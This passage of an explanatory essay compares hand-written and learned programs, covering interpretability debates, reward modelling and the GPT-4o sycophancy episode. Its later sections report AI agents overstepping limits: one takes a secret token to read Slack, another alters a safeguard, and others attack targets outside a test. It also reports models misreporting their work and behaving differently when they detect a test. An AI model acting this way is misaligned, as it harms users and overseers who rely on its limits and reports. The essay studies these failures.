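| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The network was trained on the code about three times and the mathematical pages more than four times, while about two-thirds of the collected web pages were never used. The team had selected those web pages from 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, repetition, length and language left 38.8 billion, and three rounds of removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sampled these by topic and quality and put 3.15 billion into the mix, or about one in 80 of the original documents.

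Ettinger and colleagues decided what counts as a good document when they chose examples to train a small classifier. The good examples were simple explanations from an online forum, instructions with answers, and conversations with chatbots, and the bad examples were a sample of web text. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful answer, and a diary or a poem presumably scores worse. The team sorted the web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 tiers of quality, making 480 groups. They repeated the best groups up to seven times and dropped the worst.

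The team set the proportions of the topics by experiment. They trained many small networks of 30 million weights, each on a different mix, using about five networks for every topic or source under comparison (about 120 for 24 topics). They then fitted formulas that predict test scores from the proportions, and used a computer to find the mix with the best predicted average. That mix contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a trial with larger networks, it improved the average score, but scores on 13 of the 54 tests fell slightly. When the team gave more weight to tests of question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced different mixes, so whoever chose the tests indirectly decided how much of the training text was about any given topic, such as gardening.

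Other decisions look more like the traffic rules in a driving program. To keep private information out of the PDFs, the team first tried to detect personal details, but a name and an employer appear on both a bank statement and a conference paper. They settled on asking whether a document is of a type meant for the public. Human annotators helped list the types, two language models sorted the documents, and the team used handwritten rules to choose which to delete. This removed 4.9% of the remaining documents.

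After the main training, the team trained the model in a second stage on 100 billion tokens from 24 sources. In 20 of those sources, the text had been written or rewritten by programs, mostly other language models. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources, tested them in 80 trial runs and kept five. The project's published code also reflects the work that went into data. Of its seven packages, two train the network, three prepare data and two handle testing, one of them by removing test questions from the training data.

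| | Cyc | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | About 30 million rules and an inference engine | Text, filters, proportions, tests and training code |
| Size of the result | About 3 gigabytes, at 100 bytes a rule | 64 gigabytes, at two bytes a weight |
| Cost | $200 million and 2,000 person-years | About $2.75 million for 56 days on 1,024 processors |
| To correct one fact | Edit a rule | Train further, or include the fact with the question |

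The costs aren't directly comparable. The $2.75 million excludes the pay of the 67 people who signed the paper and most of the experiments that led to the final recipe. It also excludes the labour of everyone who wrote the documents, which must be many times Cyc's, though they wrote them for their own reasons. Even with generous allowance for salaries and experiments, learning made the essential work of supplying common knowledge far cheaper, so *t* in Brooks's arithmetic was well above 1.

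The learned program is about 20 times the size of the written one by the table's estimate, compared with 7 times for weather forecasting and 100,000 times for modular addition. Much of the extra size goes to abilities that Cyc lacked, such as writing code. At roughly four bytes a token, the 5.5 trillion tokens in the main stage of this model's training fill about 22 terabytes, more than 300 times the space of the weights. The network can't have stored most of that text verbatim, so it must have kept what was useful for prediction and lost the rest.

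Olmo's weights don't retain many of the facts in its training data. Olmo 3.1 Think, a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning, scored 86.4% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 30.9% on PopQA, which asks about people and things that few texts mention. Cyc gives no answer when it has no rule, whereas a language model often produces a fluent wrong answer when it lacks a fact. The model's knowledge also has no single cutoff date, because the web pages in its training data run to December 2024 and the copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023.

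### Whether the facts or the weights are to blame

Anyone who knows logic can read Cyc's rule about eating, but nobody can point to that rule in Olmo 3's weights. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether this difference was avoidable.

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), 1a3orn argues that a network's weights are hard to read because of what the network has learned, and that matrices have little to do with it. People write about everything that exists, used to exist or could never exist. A program that predicts this writing as well as GPT-4 does must somehow represent all those things, and 1a3orn expects any such program, whatever its design, to be very hard to read at first. The essay leaves open whether it will stay that way, and compares the weights to Tycho Brahe's tables of astronomical observations, which would have looked hopeless to an astronomer in 1600 but from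 which Kepler worked out his laws. This comparison rather undermines the argument. Kepler's laws were short, so if the weights are like Brahe's tables, much of the difficulty of reading them is accidental.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, makes a related argument in a comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). If the source code of a readable AI included the fact that tyres are usually black, it would also need an entry for every other such fact and exception (such as muddy tyres), and would be too long for anyone to understand. If the code left that fact out, it would have to contain a procedure for learning it. That procedure may be short and clear, but the procedure that trained GPT-3 was too, and people call GPT-3 inscrutable. A smaller network would not help. An ordinary adult knows some 20,000 words, so a network with 175,000 weights, a millionth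 of GPT-3's, would have fewer than nine for each word and everything connected with it.

Both writers were answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for many years and thinks people should have looked for a more readable kind of program than giant matrices. Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, supports that view with a rule from computer security. To make something both complex and secure, people restrict how they build it, rather than building it in any way that works and trying to secure it afterwards. His example is a procedure that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Computers have confirmed that every starting number up to 2⁷¹ reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all numbers do. A program built without restrictions may contain puzzles like this, and then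 no one can prove that it even stops. A programmer can avoid this problem by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions.

Neural networks already obey one restriction of this kind, because every pass takes the same time. This guarantees that the calculation ends, but guarantees nothing about what it computes. Leahy's rule is sound, but it only helps if somebody finds restrictions that make a network's knowledge or goals readable while still letting it learn.

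Some of Yudkowsky's readers think he had a more modest aim. On their reading, the facts could stay unreadable as long as a separate, readable part of the program used them to choose actions according to goals that people had written down. Byrnes's question about tyres doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the facts. Stockfish has a similar division between its handwritten search and its learned network. The design works when the goal is as definite as checkmate.

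It is unclear whether separating learned facts from a handwritten decision procedure would work for a program that acts in the world. To follow a written goal such as "injure nobody", part of the program would have to learn to recognise people and injuries. If it learned a slightly wrong idea of an injury, the decision procedure would pursue the wrong thing, however readable it was. Present language models lack even this separation, since the same weights store the facts and determine the response.

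Cyc provides some evidence about the dispute. A person can read any one of its rules, but reading all 30 million at ten seconds each would take about 40 years of full-time work, and the reader still couldn't foresee how they would combine. Both the written program and the learned one are therefore hard to grasp as a whole, and that difficulty is plausibly essential. Individual facts are hard to read only in the network. This second difficulty would be accidental if Cyc did the same job, but Cyc never came near a language model's abilities, and 1a3orn's prediction is about programs that predict text equally well. Knowledge divided into readable pieces may be unable to do what Olmo 3 does.

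In an essay he labels speculation, Wyeth says he thinks somebody could write a fairly short, readable algorithm for intelligence, which would then learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One of his reasons is that a file compressed as far as possible looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. This may hold for some future program, but it can't explain why people find today's weights hard to read, because the addition networks were thousands of times longer than necessary and still opaque. Wyeth more plausibly concludes that elegant starting code doesn't guarantee safety if the program that finally runs is different and much larger.

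### How complex a predictor has to be

Wyeth also relies on a theorem that Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). It concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program. A predictor is a program that sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. Legg showed that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

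*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or on the predictor. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it, by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, one predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. It guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0, and the sequence continues as 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The predictor gets every digit of this extremely simple sequence wrong. In general, a program can generate the defeating sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. But if the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence that defeats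 it must be more complex than *n*. The predictor's own complexity can therefore be below *n* by at most a constant.

Legg also proved that a predictor can come close to this limit. Given unlimited time, a predictor of complexity about *n* + 2 log₂ *n*, plus a constant, can learn all the sequences in question. When *n* is a million bits, 2 log₂ *n* is only about 40 bits.

The theorem gives less support to the claim that opacity is essential than it seems to. It covers predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences designed to make them fail, whereas a language model has to predict only what people write. Legg himself showed that a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a billion random digits and continues with only zeros.

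Legg's measure also excludes what a predictor learns from the sequence while reading it, so a short training program that reads trillions of tokens counts as a simple predictor, however large its weights grow. The theorem applies to a finished language model only if one treats the weights as fixed and asks what the model can learn from the text it is given. Wyeth uses the theorem this way.

Even then, a lower bound doesn't show that trained weights are close to it. They could be much longer than necessary, just as a hundred-page book can contain one page of information. A long program can also be readable, as Cyc's rules are. Legg's paper does contain a warning for people who hope to prove a powerful program safe. He showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms, so a given system of mathematics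 can't prove some truths about them.

### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Researchers can measure the gap between what a task needs and what ordinary training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI applied a restriction of the kind Leahy recommends. They trained transformers to predict Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

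The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed target, and called what was left the circuit. The circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A different circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues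 predicted from this circuit, as a programmer can from reading code, that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability.

Since both kinds of network predicted code equally well, the task can't have required most of the connections in the ordinary networks' circuits. Those connections are accidental if we judge by comparing two programs that do the same job. But the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run. Nobody has tried to train a sparse Olmo 3, but if the same factors applied, its computing would cost $275 million to $2.75 billion instead of $2.75 million. That is more than Cyc cost in 40 years. As with Stockfish's threat inputs, whether the extra connections count as accidental depends on whether a limited budget is part of the task.

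The method has other limits. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and interpreting each one still took a researcher about a day. They had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to interpret the most capable models fully in this way. They also acknowledge that such models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case 1a3orn would be right. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be understood individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million weights.

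Explanations cover much less of large models trained in the usual way. When Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude, their tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect sparse networks to ordinary ones by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate each network's internal state into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to predict the other type. They propose doing this for a few kinds of behaviour that matter for safety, such as deception and refusal, because explaining those would take far less computation than explaining everything a model knows.

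## Assistant behaviour: putting what people want into an objective

A language model trained only to predict text may follow a question with an answer, an insult or more questions, because all of these follow questions on the web. To turn the model into an assistant, its makers have to decide which continuation people want. They can't write that requirement down in full, and people disagree about many of the parts that can be written down. For example, a man who asks for help with the commas in his novel may or may not want to hear that the plot makes no sense. A handwritten program that gave advice would have to settle the same question, so the difficulty is plausibly essential, although nobody has written such a program with anything like a modern assistant's abilities.

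### Learning a reward from comparisons

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that predicts text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a request, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

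Ratings often come from a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices. Developers show a person two answers to the same request and record which one the person prefers. The reward model gives each answer *y* a number *r*(*y*), and developers treat the difference between two numbers as a prediction of the choice. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

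σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

This is the function that turned scores into click probabilities in Google's ad predictor. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)).

Suppose a woman asks whether to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. Answer A calls the plan brave, and answer B warns her that she could lose everything. The reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7, so it predicts that a person will prefer B with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. The person comparing them does prefer B, so the loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. Raising B's score or lowering A's reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If a training step of size 0.5 acted directly on the two scores, B would rise to 1.01 and A would fall to 0.89, which would raise the predicted probability to 53% and cut the loss to 0.63. A real step changes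 the reward model's weights, so it also changes the scores of answers about other plans, including answers that nobody has compared.

The formula turns disagreement into a single number. If 70 out of 100 people prefer B, the loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by ln(70/30), or 0.85. The same difference would minimise the loss if all 100 people were undecided and each chose B seven times in ten. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a minority who firmly prefer A from a whole group that is unsure. Somebody also chose the 100 people and told them what to look for, and both choices affect how the assistant behaves.

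The last step trains the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after training, the usual objective is to maximise the average of

*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The second term penalizes drifting from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and may give high scores to strange ones outside that range. In the solution, π(*y*) is proportional to π₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/β). A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the assistant close to the starting model. A person has to supply this preference, as with weight decay in the addition networks.

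### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition that includes tailoring answers to quirks in the people who judge them, instead of improving the answers.

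Four days after the release, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including some that concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal.

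An invented example shows how a modest change to the reward could have had such a large effect. Suppose a candid answer gets 2 points from the main signal and 0 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 1 point from the main signal and 2 from the thumbs signal. The total reward is the main signal plus *w* times the thumbs signal, and the starting model gives the two answers with equal probability. The formula for π then gives the following results.

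| Weight *w* of the thumbs signal | Candid answer's lead in total reward | Flattering answers if β = 0.25 | If β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 12% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 88% | 62% |
| 1 | −1 | 98% | 73% |

With the smaller β, the first quarter-point of weight adds only 10 percentage points of flattery, while the second and third add 38 each. If three separate changes each added a quarter-point, a team that tested them one at a time would see flattery rise from 2% to 12% in each trial and might well accept all three, but together they would raise it to 88%. OpenAI does test many adjustments independently before combining them, and it reported that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own. Sculley and colleagues described the same entanglement in advertising systems, but here it is between parts of the objective.

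OpenAI had asked for answers that people approve of. These are usually good answers, since a thumbs-down tends to follow a real mistake. But people also approve of praise, so this objective also favoured flattery, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for. The thumbs ratings recorded only whether someone liked one answer at the time, not whether that person would be glad of such answers after six months.

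### Good scores and a bad feeling

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that the whole process produced hundreds of signals. None of the tests that could decide a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The user trials were no safeguard because they also counted thumbs-up ratings, and a test that relies on the same signal as training will tend to approve the result when that signal is misleading.

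Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before release reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and released the model because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that day OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had to replace the entire set of weights, presumably losing whatever improvements the update contained, because the flattery, unlike Tesla's rolling stop, was not a named function that engineers could disable.

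OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let problems of personality, honesty and reliability block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned a stage in which volunteers could try a model early. Each of these measures adds to the specification. OpenAI's published rules for its models already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when it released the update, but the company hadn't given that rule enough weight in its training and tests.

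### Training on insecure code

The thumbs signal in the GPT-4o episode covered all kinds of conversation, but Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study from the same year, summarises their experiment.

Researchers took models that companies had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained them further on conversations in which the assistant's code contained security flaws. The resulting models wrote insecure code, and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model for writing code.

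In one control, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so further training on programming isn't enough to produce the effect. In another, models trained on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational did not change either, so the flaws themselves aren't enough. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant. Writing a vulnerable program for a class on security is helpful, but slipping the same vulnerability into a customer's website is not.

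One explanation is that the examples fitted two lessons equally well. A model could learn to write insecure code when asked for code, or to act as an assistant that harms the people it works for. Either lesson would reproduce the training examples, which contained no questions about history or marriage to distinguish the two. The car that might learn to stop for traffic instead of for the sign has the same problem. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. This is compatible with the first explanation, because a model that learns to be a harmful assistant has to unlearn being a harmless one. The secure-code control rules out the simplest kind of erosion, in which any further training weakens the effects of earlier training.

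Adding a vulnerable function to a written program creates a serious problem, but it doesn't change what the program tells people about their marriages. In a learned model the two are linked because of how the model represents behaviour, so the link is accidental by the test of comparing a written program with a learned one. It may also be useful. If the effects of training on bad code can spread to everything else, the effects of training on good conduct in a few thousand situations may spread too. Companies depend on this because they can't supply an example of every situation.

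### The specification returns as prose

OpenAI published the first version of its rules, the Model Spec, in May 2024. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision on 12 February 2025, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec is a specification in Brooks's sense. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, reads the Spec as three specifications: a chain of command with five levels, a set of rules for safety and a set of rules for performance. The chain of command determines whose instruction prevails when, for example, a company that builds a product on the model forbids something one of its customers requests.

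No compiler turns this document into weights, so its contents have to be conveyed through training. One of the reward signals that OpenAI lists measures whether an answer follows the Model Spec. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI (2026) also describes training the model on a large and varied set of examples that apply the principles to realistic situations. Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then uses such principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices replace some human comparisons in training a reward model. At both companies people write the rules, but the model learns them from examples and scores, so a rule's effect depends on how well the examples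 and scores represent it.

A model can also receive text in its instructions, without being trained on it. OpenAI tested this with a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. The tests used imitations of workplace software and ambiguous instructions designed to cause mistakes, so mistakes were much more common than in ordinary use.

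| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | With it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

A few paragraphs of instructions in English prevented about four-fifths of the older model's unauthorised transactions. They made much less difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions, and they didn't reduce its data leaks. Neither training nor instructions brought unauthorised transactions to zero. A line of ordinary code that refuses every payment until the user presses a button would prevent them all, provided that all payments pass through it. Ordinary code is less suited to deciding which emails are sensitive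 enough to need approval, because that depends on what they mean.

### Staying within scope

"Do only what the user has authorised" takes one line to write. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, less than four weeks later, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users what work it had done. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

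According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new version was also less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. But it was more likely to carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance the two. A good assistant looks elsewhere for information when a web page fails to load, but usually stops when a page refuses access. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages the assistant to find a way round in both cases, unless something else in the objective distinguishes them. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round this kind of access warning in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

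Part of the difficulty is that requests seldom state their scope. OpenAI gives examples from a simulation in which it reran 54,218 of its employees' past tasks. A user asked Astra to find out why people were receiving duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. Another user asked for emergency changes to go live directly from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard blocked this, and Astra altered it to allow an exception. Some engineers would say that the second user had authorised this by asking for the result, and others would say that no individual user could authorise it. OpenAI's monitor flagged both cases as severe, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The law uses the same kind of standard when a legislature can't list every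 case, and judges have to apply it.

Such cases were rare. Astra received 34 flags at that level or above, about one for every 1,600 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A written program for fixing notifications could go wrong in fewer ways, because it could take only the actions its programmers had given it. What a request authorises becomes a pressing question when a program can take almost any action, whether people write it or train it.

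Stating the scope more clearly helps a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by contributing malicious code to a simulated open-source project. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Most of the violations therefore depended on a gap in the specification that one added restriction could close.

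The gap doesn't explain everything, because Astra often recognised the boundary. In a group of runs that AISI examined because they were likely to lead to violations, Astra's written reasoning always considered the scope, but Astra still often violated it. Astra frequently asked for permission to act, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automatic replies, and in some cases its reasoning identified them as automatic. A model can interpret an instruction correctly and still not follow it, so better comprehension alone won't solve the problem.

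Testing is also harder than it was for cars. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs that Astra recognised a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies. The calculation of how many stop signs a car must pass assumes that the car behaves in tests as it does on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke that assumption by reducing their emissions when they detected a test, but people had written the code that did this, and investigators could find it.

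OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still investigating why. Honest reporting was one of the two requirements GPT-6.1 failed to meet. Hardly anyone disputes this requirement, unlike the limits of authorisation, so the difficulty of instilling it seems to come mostly from the training method and is, to that extent, accidental.

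### What a program that reads English takes over

Despite these failures, the models do a lot of interpretation. In any earlier programming language, a policy of asking before "sending certain communications" would have been a comment that the computer ignored. A programmer would have had to define a communication, list the kinds that mattered and write a test for each. GPT-5.6 Sol could act on the policy as written, if imperfectly. AISI's change to the scope of its exercise also changed Astra's behaviour without retraining or new code.

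The models do more than let people use English, which Brooks might have called only a better means of expression. OpenAI describes Astra as filling routine gaps in a request from context, and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. Someone who asks for a sign-up form for a village fair doesn't mention that it should reject an empty name or work on a phone. Under Brooks's definition, deciding such details is part of specifying the product, so it is essential work. A model can decide many of them well because most people would want the same thing, and their writing shows what that is. For these details *t* is greater than 1, as it was when Olmo 3 learned common knowledge that Cyc's staff had to write down.

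However, someone else may have influenced the details that a user leaves out. A model fills these gaps with habits it acquired from its training text and from the reward signals its makers chose. If a user doesn't specify how frank an assistant should be, its frankness depends on those signals, and in the last week of April 2025 they produced very little. Users have less to specify, but a decision about the reward affects hundreds of millions of people who may never learn that anyone made it.

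The model also has much less guidance when people want different things, or when one person hasn't yet decided. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit everyone, and planned to let users choose among several. This is sensible for matters of taste, since each user can say in a sentence how much praise they want with an answer. It doesn't settle what an assistant should do for a man who wants it to confirm a delusion, or for a user whose task would go faster if the assistant deceived the volunteers who maintain an open-source project. The volunteers have given the assistant no instructions. Someone has to decide how much their interests count against the user's request, even if the model understands everyone involved perfectly.
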